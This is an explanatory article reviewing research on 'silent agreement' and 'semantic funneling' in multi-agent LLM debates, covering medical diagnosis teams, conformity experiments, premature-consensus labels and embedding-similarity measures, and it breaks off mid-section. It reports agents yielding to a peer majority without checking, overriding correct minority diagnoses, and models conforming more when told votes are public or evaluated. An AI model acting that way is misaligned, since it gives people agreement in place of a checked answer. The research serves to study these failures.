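# Silent agreement and semantic funneling: how groups of LLM agents converge without debate

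## What do silent agreement and semantic funneling mean?

Silent agreement and semantic funneling are two ways a group of AI programs can settle on a single answer. In silent agreement, the group reaches an answer that no member has criticized or checked. In semantic funneling, the programs' messages become closer in meaning from round to round. Both names date from 2025 and come from experiments in which researchers had several language models discuss a question, usually in the hope that a group would do better than one model alone.

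### Agents and debates

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is an LLM with a role, a set of instructions and a record of the conversation so far. The same model can run every agent in a group, and often only a paragraph of instructions makes one agent a "cardiologist" and another a "skeptic". The other agents appear to each agent only as text that the surrounding software adds to its input. In the tests of *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the entire peer group consists of seven lines of the form "Participant 1: C", followed by a request for the agent's own answer.

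Such groups usually use multi-agent debate, which *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) splits into a debate stage and a decision stage. Each agent first answers the question without seeing any other answer. The software then sends every answer, often with the reasoning behind it, to all the other agents. After reading these, each agent keeps or changes its answer. The exchange repeats for a set number of rounds, though many systems stop as soon as the agents agree, whether or not the answer is right. In the decision stage, the software typically takes a majority vote over the last round's answers.

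Open-ended tasks tend to finish with a summary because there is nothing to vote on. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had agents with personas such as "The Skeptic" take turns discussing a research topic, each reading the discussion so far. An "Editor" agent or the group then wrote the discussion up as one research proposal.

The first answers are "independent" only in the sense that the agents have not communicated. Their errors may still be statistically related, as Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. The researchers put 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five agents, all running on GPT-4o with random variation set to the minimum. Before any agent had read another's answer, the five disagreed on only 1,048 questions, so they were unanimous on nearly four in five.

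### Silent agreement

The term "silent agreement" comes from *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of LLM teams that diagnose medical cases. It describes a team that settles on one diagnosis too early, without debating it, evaluating it or considering alternatives. In the paper's opening example, the agents choose different options at first, then nobody offers a further view, and the team returns a wrong diagnosis. The researchers counted a diagnostic error as a "silent agreement failure" if the agents reached it without meaningful discussion, critique or verification. Such failures made up most of the errors of two existing medical systems.

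The definition covers how a team reaches an answer, not whether the answer is correct. A team can agree silently on the right diagnosis, and Wang and colleagues counted those cases too, in a separate "silent rate". The definition also doesn't specify why the agents were silent. They may have had nothing to add, or their instructions may have rewarded quick agreement. The word "meaningful" is the weak point, because somebody has to judge how much discussion a question deserved. Easy cases need little discussion, so silence on them isn't a fault.

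Later writers have used the term more loosely. In *Digital Pantheon*, a simulation of coalition talks between political parties, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) credit Cui and colleagues with documenting silent agreement "where agents capitulate to the majority answer". Cui and colleagues, who took the term from Wang and colleagues, wrote that agents with divergent opinions "remain silent during the discussion due to conformity", so that the group ends with an incorrect answer. They added conformity as the cause, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a tendency to favor the majority's answer. The paraphrase in *Digital Pantheon* combines that description with the statement about silence.

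The difference affects which cases are counted. If five agents give the same answer at the outset and stop there, they have agreed silently in the original sense, but none has capitulated. An agent that gives in after arguing for three rounds has capitulated, but not silently. Wang and colleagues' definition is more useful because an observer can apply it to a transcript without guessing why an agent changed its answer.

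Two related ideas from 2026 sound similar. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) call an agent "silent" when it states the majority's answer while its internal activations still carry a premise of its original answer. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) mathematically models agents that withhold dissent. In that model, discussion improves a team's answers when the rate of withholding is below a critical threshold and adds nothing above it.

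### Funneling, and how to measure meaning

Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, described a conversational "funneling effect" in debates between pairs of agents. The arguments were most varied in the first round and grew less varied afterwards. Reza took this as a sign that the agents were focusing on their main points of disagreement. On that interpretation, funneling can be healthy, because a conversation between two people also narrows when they drop side issues and concentrate on their real disagreement.

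Claims like this depend on turning meaning into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow from the origin, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For the arrows (3,4) and (4,3), multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each arrow has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing 24 by the product of the lengths, 5×5, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so (3,4) and (6,8), which point in the same direction, have a similarity of exactly 1. Researchers often report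 cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 for the first pair.

A common measure for a group is the average similarity over all pairs. Suppose three agents' first messages have the embeddings (3,4), (4,3) and (5,0). The three pairs score 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of about 0.79. If the third agent's next message moves to (4,3) and the other two stay the same, the pairs score 0.96, 0.96 and 1, and the average rises to about 0.97. This rise is a small example of funneling. A monitoring program might raise an alert when the average crosses a threshold, say 0.9. The average shows that the messages became alike in content, but it doesn't show why or whether the third agent was right to move.

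"Semantic funneling" has no agreed definition, and neighboring terms measure different things:

- **Semantic collapse.** Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, mean by this that a long conversation explores less and less new ground, and that separate conversations end up in similar places. They compare each block of ten rounds with the first block of the same run, and separate runs with one another. Vocabulary kept growing in their runs while the meaning stayed close to where it began, so a count of new words would have missed the effect.
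- **Diversity collapse.** Chen and colleagues use this for premature consensus that leaves a pool of proposals, drawn from many separate sessions, too much alike. Within a session they found the opposite movement: the spread of ideas widened over the rounds around a stable center.
- **Semantic compression.** *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) infers this from a fall in the "intrinsic dimensionality" of the agents' embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions in which the texts still vary.

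Chen and colleagues' result shows that one system can narrow across sessions and widen within them, so the terms are not interchangeable. The definition of funneling closest to Reza's usage is a decline, over rounds, in the variety of meaning in a group of agents' statements. By this definition, funneling and silent agreement can occur separately. A group may funnel while arguing vigorously, and a group that was unanimous from the start can barely funnel because it has almost no variety to lose.

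### Four routes to the same answer

Suppose five agents read the notes on a breathless patient and all end up diagnosing a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. They could have reached that agreement in at least four different ways.

The notes may point clearly to a clot, so that each agent would have found it alone by weighing the evidence properly. People hope for this kind of agreement when they ask several experts.

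Alternatively, each of the five agents may have been going to say "clot" on its own, because they all learned from much the same text and share the same blind spot. Chen and colleagues note that developers often build groups from models with common training data and common alignment objectives (the targets that later training uses to shape a model's behavior), so interaction can amplify shared assumptions instead of adding variety. The transcript would look the same if the agents had agreed because the evidence was good, so telling the two cases apart takes an outside check, such as a known correct answer. Shared habits can also narrow a conversation when no peers are present. Kong and colleagues saw a similar leveling-off when a single model kept responding to its own output.

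In a third scenario, the agents began with different diagnoses. One agent persuaded the others by argument when it pointed to a swollen calf in the notes, and they changed their diagnosis because of that observation.

Finally, some agents may have changed their answer merely because the others had given a different one. Cui and colleagues put this kind of yielding into a formula for the probability that an agent gives answer r:

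P(r) = P_in(r) × exp(β × S(r)) / Z

P_in(r) is the probability that the agent would give r without peer influence, and S(r) is a score for how well r matches what the peers have said. β sets the strength of conformity. It is positive if the agent leans toward its peers and negative if its instructions push it away from them. Z rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent alone would answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, all its peers have answered B (so S is 1 for B and 0 for A), and β is 1. The weight of B grows from 0.3 to 0.3 × 2.718, about 0.82, while the weight of A stays at 0.7. After rescaling, the agent answers B 54% of the time, so it now prefers B even though the calculation included no argument for it. The formula is more a way of thinking about conformity than a measurement of it, and it has no separate term for a peer who makes a good point.

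Experiments can distinguish some of these routes. Hao and colleagues gave each agent its second turn under three parallel conditions: with no information about peers, with the peers' bare answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. They call a change "strict conformity" only if the agent keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone but adopts a peer's answer when it sees the bare answers. If it adopts a peer's answer only when it also sees the reasoning, they call the change "reasoning-only peer adoption". Even without information about peers, 37% of the answers changed, and an observer who saw only the debate might have credited many of those changes to the group. The labels describe only patterns of response, so a change that follows an argument may still make the answer worse.

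Even with such controls, persuasion is hard to tell from yielding, because an answer given without reasons is still evidence. If four competent people independently disagree with someone, that person has a reason to reconsider. Disagreement from four copies of one model is a much weaker reason, perhaps little better than a single answer.

### Human precedents and where they stop

Psychologists found the same problem in people. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a reference line, a task that people working alone almost never get wrong. All but one member of each group were actors, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real subject spoke. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 subjects erred on 36.8% of those trials, and that a later analysis of 44 close replications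 found an average of 25%. In their own replication in Bern, subjects erred on 33% of those trials, or 25% when they were paid for correct answers.

In Asch's experiment, about 68% of the responses on the critical trials were independent. *Manufacturing Pessimism* uses this figure to dispute the common textbook claim that the experiment proves people follow the crowd. Asch's interviews also showed that participants yielded for different reasons. Some had come to doubt their own judgment, while others had seen the right answer all along but did not want to stand out.

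Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named informational and normative influence in 1955. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) that people under informational influence want to be right and treat others' answers as evidence, while people under normative influence want to be accepted and to avoid conflict.

The comparison with LLMs is doubtful for normative influence. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) hold that social pressure has "no meaningful analog in the LLM setting", and they use the two terms only as labels for experimental conditions. They had six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fill a blank in a sentence before and after reading the supposed choices of other participants. All six shifted toward the group's word when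 it was a plausible alternative, but almost never when its meaning was far from their own choice. Asch's subjects, by contrast, are famous for going along with plain errors. The LLM test covers only ten sentences, so it cannot establish that these models resist plain errors in general.

The parallel is stronger in behavior. Bito and colleagues had six models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.1, vote on whether a room should display an apple or a banana. There was no right answer, and the prompt assigned each model a private preference that its peers contradicted. Four of the six followed their peers more often when the prompt described the vote as public. Five did when the prompt also said the vote would count toward a later performance evaluation, although no evaluation was coming. The models may just be reproducing a pattern that is common in human writing about meetings. *Disentangling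 the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) warns that a model's account of its own motives probably reflects phrasing in its training text, so asking the models would not settle the matter.

The other standard precedent is groupthink. In *Group think*, Janis used the word for what happens when a close-knit group seeks agreement so strongly that it loses a realistic view of its options. His cases included the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation of the Vietnam War, according to an article in The Psychologist. Wang and colleagues compare silent agreement to groupthink, and the outcomes do look similar, since members don't raise objections and the group accepts a weak decision. But Janis explains groupthink by morale and by loyalty to colleagues and to policies already chosen. Five agents that a program has just created to answer one question have no such history together, so their lack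 of dissent must have another explanation, such as their common training, their instructions or the text they read from one another.

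## How often do agent groups settle without discussion?

Wang and colleagues first counted silent agreement in two medical systems, MedAgents and MDAgents, which give several agents specialist roles and combine their opinions into one answer. They used the hardest questions from two medical datasets. MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and PubMedQA asks for a "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on a research abstract. MedAgents agreed silently on 64% of the MedQA questions and 89% of the PubMedQA questions. MDAgents did so on 61% of the questions from each dataset.

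### What counted as silence

The definition of silent agreement does not specify how much discussion is enough, but Wang and colleagues use a more exact rule when they test the Catfish Agent, an extra agent that dissents on purpose. They classify a case as silent if no agent responds, and they count only "intermediate" questions. A single agent answers each "basic" question, and the procedure forces agents to respond on "advanced" ones. On an intermediate question, each expert gives a first diagnosis and reads the others'. It may then join the discussion if it disagrees or has something to add, or it may pass.

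Silence in this sense means that every agent passed, which can happen only if the system lets agents decline to speak. A debate program that requires a new message from each agent in every round would have a silent rate of zero, even if each message only repeated the last. Agents can also stay silent while they disagree, as they did in the paper's opening example.

The headline 61% silence rate for MDAgents on MedQA is hard to reconcile with the exact rule. When the researchers ran MedQA without the Catfish Agent, 34 questions were intermediate, and 21 of those (61.8%) were silent. If that run covered 100 questions, as the paper's whole-number accuracies suggest, at most 34% could be silent under the exact rule. The 61% would then have to describe only the intermediate questions or depend on a looser rule, so it is not safe to conclude that MDAgents convened a group and got no discussion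 on six questions in ten.

### Did silence go with failure?

Wang and colleagues call silent agreement "a dominant failure type" in these systems, because most of the wrong answers were silent. But most of the answers were silent anyway. If a group is silent on 89% of all questions, about 89% of its failures will be silent even if silence does no harm. A more informative figure is the share of failures that were silent divided by the share of all questions that were silent:

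| System and dataset | Silent share of all questions | Silent share of failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents, MedQA | 64.0% | 61.9% | 0.97 |
| MedAgents, PubMedQA | 89.0% | 90.7% | 1.02 |
| MDAgents, MedQA | 61.0% | 68.1% | 1.12 |
| MDAgents, PubMedQA | 61.0% | 64.0% | 1.05 |

A ratio of 1 means that silent questions failed as often as questions in general. They failed slightly less often in the first row and slightly more often in the other three.

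The ratio understates the contrast for two reasons. First, the systems got most of these hard questions wrong, which leaves little room for the failure rate on silent questions to exceed the average. With GPT-4o, MDAgents answered only 11% of the PubMedQA questions correctly, so even if it had failed on every silent question, the ratio could not have exceeded 1/0.89, or 1.12. Second, the ratio compares silent questions with an average over all questions, most of which are silent. Combining the table with the paper's GPT-4o accuracies gives MDAgents a failure rate of about 71% on silent MedQA questions and 52% on the others. For MedAgents, the same calculation gives 55% and 60%, so it did slightly better on the silent questions.

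The paper also reports chi-squared tests, which compare the observed counts with those expected if silence and failure were unrelated. The results are 5.345 for MDAgents (p = 0.021) and 5.896 for MedAgents (p = 0.015), and values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. Wang and colleagues report one test per system, although they used two datasets, and they don't give the counts. A rough reconstruction, assuming 100 questions per dataset and the GPT-4o accuracies, gives MDAgents about 3.8 on MedQA, 3.1 on PubMedQA and 6.1 for the two combined, so the published result is plausible. For MedAgents, the same method gives only about 0.3, 1.7 and 1.9, and using the accuracies for the smaller GPT-4o-mini doesn't raise any of these to 3.84. The published MedAgents result is therefore hard to reconcile with the published percentages.

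Pooling the datasets could produce an association between silence and errors even if silence made no difference within either one, because MedAgents was both more often silent and less accurate on PubMedQA than on MedQA. Even a sound association would not show that silence caused the errors. Agents may have nothing to add when they share a false belief, and discussion might not have helped them. Without the Catfish Agent, only 5 of the 13 intermediate cases that included discussion ended in correct answers.

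### An audit of six medical systems

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of newer models. Its May 2026 version covers 14,400 cases. Six medical systems, including MedAgents and MDAgents, each answered 100 questions from each of six datasets with each of four models. Three of the datasets include a medical image with each question. For the text questions, the models were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small Qwen3-8B.

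To find out what goes wrong in such groups, the researchers had GPT-5.2 describe the errors in 720 logs, and two clinical experts merged the descriptions into ten types of failure. Gemini-3-Flash then audited the cases at fixed steps, judging whether each relevant failure was present. Medical experts checked 400 of its judgments. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 failures among the 200 steps it had passed, so all the rates from this audit are approximate.

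The audit's case counts show that some of the systems seldom held a discussion, though silence itself is not one of the ten types. In Multi-Agent Conversation, several agents analyze the case, and a supervisor agent starts another round only if it finds no consensus. Only 235 of 2,395 cases, about 10%, went past the first round. MDAgents sent 476 of its 2,395 cases to more than one agent and had a single agent answer the rest. With GPT-5.2, a strong model, it sent only 48 of 600 cases to a group, and none of the 100 MedQA questions were among them.

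When agents did have to speak again, they seldom said anything new. The auditor looked for turns in which an agent restated an initial view without adding information or correcting anything, and found at least one in 98.4% of the cases it could check. The rate per turn was 86.9%. Such repetition is probably the closest equivalent to silence in systems that don't let agents pass, but it is a poor predictor of error. With GPT-5.2, MedAgents had at least one such turn on all 100 MedQA questions and still answered 93 of them correctly.

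Two rarer failures come closer to harmful agreement:

- **Suppression of a correct minority.** In 5.11% of cases, at least one agent had the right answer and the system kept the majority's wrong one. In one brain scan, an agent in the role of radiologist noticed enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but two others read them as normal, and the agent that wrote the summary followed the two.
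- **Neglect of contradictions.** In 5.48% of cases, the final step ignored a conflict between the agents' reasons. Three specialists in one cancer case all chose option E but relied on incompatible rules for staging the lymph nodes. The summarizing agent put this down to terminology.

The 5.11% figure covers all audited cases, including the many in which the agents never disagreed or the majority was right. It therefore understates how often a correct minority loses when there is one. Zhu and colleagues report that the suppression rate rises from just under 4% at the first round's summary and decision steps to between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Cases that end early drop out, so the later rounds contain a larger share of disputed questions, and only a disputed question can have a minority. The rise therefore doesn't show that further discussion suppresses dissent.

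### Premature consensus in failed debates

The largest count outside medicine comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, coding, general knowledge and questions that require several pieces of evidence. Most teams had three, five or seven agents, using open-weight models (models anyone can download) from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers labeled 1,913 debates with "premature consensus", which they define as agents converging too early or following the majority without independently checking the answer.

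The rate is 59.6% of 3,211 failures, not of all tasks. Of the 7,300 tasks, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the 3,211 that had run for more than one round. The other 332 are the closest match to silent agreement in its original sense, because debates normally stopped at once if the agents' independent first answers all agreed. By this measure, only about 9% of the failures happened without any exchange, compared with the 62% to 91% that Wang and colleagues attributed to silent agreement.

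Much of that difference probably comes from the debate procedure. The agents in these debates had to answer again in every round until they agreed, so they could not pass and leave a disagreement unresolved. Many teams also combined different models, which makes them less likely to be unanimous at the start. About a quarter of all debates still ended after one round, and roughly 82% of those ended with the correct answer.

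A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned the labels. It summarized each failed debate, proposed three to eight descriptive tags with supporting evidence, and sorted the tags into categories that the researchers refined as they went. A debate can have several labels, so premature consensus may not have caused every failure in the 59.6% of debates given that label. The most common label, given to 62.1% of the debates, was for agents that kept a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a correction. Human annotators also labeled 200 of the failed debates, and the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 against their agreed judgments, where 1 would mean no missed or mistaken labels.

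Hindsight is a harder problem, because the instructions for labeling failed debates presupposed a failure, and agreement on a wrong answer easily looks premature to a reader who knows it was wrong. Pitre and colleagues compared the failures with 500 successful debates and found premature consensus in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, after adjusting for the mix of datasets. But they labeled the successes with a different prompt, which asked for errors without revealing the outcome, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the gap.

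Another part of the same study avoids this difficulty. The researchers took 152 questions and chose one correct and one incorrect debate on each. A different model, GPT-6 Luna, then labeled all 304 debates without knowing which had ended correctly. It found premature consensus in 134 (44%), split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. The label may still describe something real about how the agents talked, since two independent rounds of labeling agreed on 81% of the debates. But the almost even split is a strong reason not to treat 59.6% as a measure of the harm premature consensus does.

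Outcomes for correct minorities are less affected by hindsight because they depend on the agents' recorded answers, not on opinions about what was premature. In 13.5% of debates, at least one agent in the minority started with the correct answer and the group finished with a wrong one. In 5.8%, a correct minority started against a wrong majority and the group finished with the right answer. The first figure is well above the 5.11% that Zhu and colleagues found, but the two are not directly comparable because the medical systems used stronger models and often stopped before any disagreement could develop.

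### When agents fail to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents could settle on an arbitrary number, which should be easy if language models simply tend to agree. Each agent started with a random value between 0 and 50, and no number was better than any other. In every round it proposed a whole number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all of them then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting values.

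Only 41.6% of 600 runs without malicious agents succeeded, even though the prompt told each agent to look at what most of the others were proposing and to help the group reach consensus. Most of the unsuccessful runs ran out of time. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning that malicious agents might be present cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

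This task differs from question answering in important ways, so the result is not necessarily evidence against silent agreement. Agents with the same training often start with the same answer to a question, as the five GPT-4o agents in the experiment by Hao and colleagues usually did. With random starting numbers, the chance that even four agents begin with the same number is less than one in 100,000, so they have to converge entirely through conversation. They also have no evidence to use in arguing for a number. An agent can defend a diagnosis by pointing to a symptom, but nothing in the task favors 17 over 32, and at first there may be no majority to follow.

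The rules for finishing also differ. A question-answering system typically takes a majority vote or lets a moderator choose, so it returns one answer even if the agents still disagree. In the number game, a run failed if even one agent had a different number. High rates of silent agreement on questions are therefore compatible with low rates of success in the game. Together, they suggest that agents settle questions quickly more because they share first answers and the procedures always produce a result than because they are generally good at reaching agreement. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family, so larger models may do much better at the game.

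A follow-up, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), examines agreement when some agents are faulty or hostile. Classical theory guarantees that a fixed algorithm can get the honest agents to agree if hostile ones make up less than a third of the group. Prompted agents could fail to agree through discussion even under that condition. Passing their proposals through a classical filter, a fixed rule designed to limit the influence of faulty values, restored agreement in groups where every agent could hear every other.

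## Do agents' statements grow more alike as they talk?

Most discussions have no exact number to agree on, so researchers who look for convergence usually compare the texts themselves. They make three different comparisons, which are easy to confuse:

- **Similarity between agents:** how close the statements of different agents are in the same round.
- **Drift over time:** how far an agent, or a whole conversation, has moved from what it produced earlier.
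- **Similarity between runs:** how close separate conversations are when they start from the same instructions.

A made-up example with two-number embeddings shows how similarity between agents, drift from their starting points, and similarity between runs can differ. Agent A starts at (5,0) and agent B at (4,3), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. After one round both are at (3,4), and their similarity is 1. A has drifted from its start by a cosine distance of 0.4, and B by only 0.04. In a second run, the same two agents both finish at (5,0). The agents match at the end of each run, but the similarity between the two endpoints is only 0.6.

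### Debates between two personas

Reza, who described the "funneling effect", mainly measured similarity between agents. The agents debated 362 posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Both debaters ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. One was an "evidence-driven analyst" whose goal was truth, and the other was a "values-focused ethicist" whose goal was persuasion. A language model with a neutral persona moderated, and none of the agents had instructions to reach consensus.

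At the end of each debate, Reza embedded the two agents' final stances and computed their cosine similarity. The average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. This increase of 0.012 is small compared with the standard deviation between topics, which was about 0.08. The funneling appeared in a second measure, the average cosine distance between all arguments in a round. This distance fell early and then leveled off.

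Reza concluded that the tendency to agree was robust even on contentious topics, because Levene's test found no significant difference between those topics and the others. That test compares how widely two sets of scores are spread, not their averages, so contentious debates could have ended in less agreement on average without the test detecting it.

A second experiment made agreement harder. Two gpt-oss-20B agents, both with a "contrarian debater" persona and the goal of persuasion, debated 100 topics for five rounds. With a neutral moderator, their final similarity scores were widely scattered, and many fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Variety dropped after the first round and then stayed roughly flat. When Reza replaced the moderator with a "consensus builder" that prompted the agents to look for common ground, fewer debates ended below 0.7 and most scores were between 0.8 and 0.95.

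The moderator comparison is easier to interpret than the contrarian one because the debaters' model and personas stayed the same. The contrarians differed from the analyst and the ethicist in both model and persona, so their weaker convergence can't be attributed to the persona alone. The agents' ratings of their own confidence and mental effort barely changed with the moderator. Reza inferred that the moderator had changed the conversation without changing how the agents reasoned, but acknowledges that self-ratings are weak evidence for this.

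Round-by-round figures for three of the three-round debates show similarity and drift side by side. "Stance shift" is the cosine distance from the previous stance.

| Topic | Similarity between agents, rounds 1, 2, 3 | Stance shift, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolishing US airport security agency | 0.715, 0.952, 1.000 | 0.248, 0.159, 0.062 |
| Racist claim about Detroit's decline | 0.859, 0.992, 0.993 | 0.557, 0.101, 0.038 |
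| Film critics judging by ideology | 0.793, 0.726, 0.770 | 0.129, 0.113, 0.130 |

In the airport debate, the agents' statements shifted less in each round as their stances converged. A similarity that rounds to 1.000 probably means that the two final texts were almost word for word the same. In the film debate, the statements kept shifting by about the same amount without getting closer, so drift alone doesn't show convergence. Reza presents the film debate as a case of polarization, but its agents finished with a similarity of 0.770. Two texts about film critics share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they can score fairly high even when their writers disagree.

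### What would the score be without a debate?

The main gap in Reza's experiment is the lack of an independent baseline. The per-round figures begin at the end of round 1, and no pair of agents wrote about a topic without debating it. The average of 0.88 therefore doesn't show how much convergence the debates caused. If the analyst and the ethicist had each stated a final position alone and their positions had scored 0.85, the three-round debates would have added only 0.03. If their positions had scored 0.50, the debates would have added 0.38.

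In the Detroit debate, for example, the largest change by far came in the first round, when the agents moved away from the racist premise. A single Llama model would probably have rejected that premise too, and two copies rejecting it separately would have produced similar texts.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation. Pairs of GPT-5 agents played a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to pick it out. Human partners who play this game develop private shorthand, such as "the batman". For the baseline, the researchers built "pseudo-dyads" by matching rounds from two different pairs that were describing the same shape at a similar stage, so the two speakers had never talked to each other.

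Among the agents, about 98% of turns contained wording that both speakers used, in real pairs (0.979) and pseudo-dyads (0.982) alike, so the high overlap in real pairs is not evidence that the agents adapted to each other. Humans did adapt to their partners. Only about one turn in five in their real pairs contained shared wording, but the odds were nearly seven times as high as in the pseudo-dyads.

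The GPT-5 agents may still have influenced each other. Their turns were about eight times as long as the human ones, so almost any two would share some wording, and a measure that starts at 98% can rise only slightly. On a finer count of how much wording the speakers shared, real agent pairs scored modestly higher than pseudo-dyads in the middle rounds. The agents in the pseudo-dyads had also already talked with somebody else, so they are a baseline for the effect of a particular partner, not of conversation in general.

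Human conversation is another possible baseline. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated chatrooms with eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Llama 4, and compared them with recorded human chats. Successive messages were more alike in the simulated chats than in the human ones, whether they came from different speakers or the same speaker. Similarity was highest for debate topics, one of three kinds tested, which is another reason to expect high scores in Reza's debates.

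Bian and colleagues also compared every pair of turns within the first 30. Messages by the same agent resembled one another most, and similarity generally rose as the chats went on, probably in part because early topics persisted. When the first message of one chat mentioned a park, the agents kept talking about picnics and relaxing there without suggesting anywhere else. Keywords from the first seven turns kept more weight in later turns than they did in human chats, although first-turn keywords persisted less with the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The rise in similarity is consistent with funneling, but this study also didn't compare the chats with agents writing alone.

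### When agents label the same text

Unlike debaters, who have a reason to hold on to different positions, agents that label text together are supposed to agree on one label, so some convergence is intended. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* simulated 7,500 such discussions, using 500 online comments on which human annotators had disagreed about toxicity. The agents had to give each comment a "code", a short label for its theme, as social scientists do when they analyze interviews.

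Groups contained two, three or five different models, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 70B and Mistral. Each model first wrote a code alone. The models then took turns revising their codes for one to five rounds, and were shown one-sentence summaries of all earlier turns. Finally, each model wrote a "synthesis" code.

The agents' wording converged, as measured by ROUGE, a family of scores for the words and phrases that two texts share. With the most formal of five prompts, groups of three models had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.69 after one round and 0.77 after four. Scores for pairs were more erratic, at 0.77 after one round, 0.51 after two and 0.78 after four. The largest gains came at the end of the discussions, and the request for a synthesis may account for some of them.

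The evidence that meaning converged is less clear. Average cosine similarity between codes rose during the discussions but fell back at the end, so the overall increase was small. The stronger claim rests on a fall in intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the codes vary. Points along a bent wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because they vary only along the wire's length.

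The researchers estimated the dimension from nearest neighbors. For each code's embedding, they took the distance to the nearest other code, r₁, and to the second nearest, r₂. If the points are spread fairly evenly in d dimensions, the ratio of these distances follows a simple rule:

P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d), for m ≥ 1

Half the points should therefore have a ratio above 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, about 1.41 in two and about 1.09 in eight. In high dimensions, volume grows so quickly with distance that the second-nearest neighbor is usually almost as close as the nearest.

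In groups of three models, the estimate fell from 7.94 before the discussion to 0.64 at the end, and in groups of five it fell from 7.66 to 0.42. More than half of each drop came with the first exchange. In pairs, the estimate fell only from 13.55 to 13.11.

By the formula, a value of 0.42 means that half the codes were more than five times as far from their second-nearest neighbor as from their nearest. This would happen if many codes had a near-duplicate, as they would when several agents adopt nearly the same code for the same comment. The value can't be a count of directions, since even points along a line have a dimension of 1. The fall is therefore better evidence that the agents copied or merged labels than that they saw fewer themes across the 500 comments. Something besides discussion also affects the estimate, because it was 13.55 for pairs and below 8 for larger groups before any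 agent had read another's code.

In one discussion from the paper, five models started with codes that included "Misguided Compassion" and "Compassion Fatigue & Blaming Policy", and all finished with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The final code combines parts of several of the first codes, but the researchers call the change "semantic flattening" because it may erase distinct themes. In another discussion, the models settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which the researchers judged to keep the central meaning of the originals. Word overlap rose sharply in both, so the scores alone couldn't show whether a merger had kept the original meaning or lost themes. As in Reza's debates, there was no baseline in which models revised their codes repeatedly without seeing their peers' codes.

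### Drift without a partner

An agent's text can change over many rounds merely because the agent keeps writing. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested for this with eight copies of Qwen3-122B. Each copy received one of two private briefs about how to divide a public budget, and the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after the talks, each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets, and the researchers added up the changes in its scores on five traits.

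Copies that talked changed more than copies that only read the brief, by 0.917 points in one scenario and 0.912 in another, or about 0.18 points per trait. Copies that wrote a similar number of messages in private, with no partner, also changed more than those that only read the brief, by 0.688 and 0.713 points, or roughly three-quarters of the effect of conversation. The difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant in either scenario. These changes were measured with a questionnaire rather than from the content of a debate, but the result suggests that an agent's drift may not all come from its peers.

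### Conversations of up to 1,000 rounds

Kong and colleagues studied drift over much longer conversations. Three copies of a model talked with no task, topic or outside information, under a prompt that placed them in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". The researchers ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

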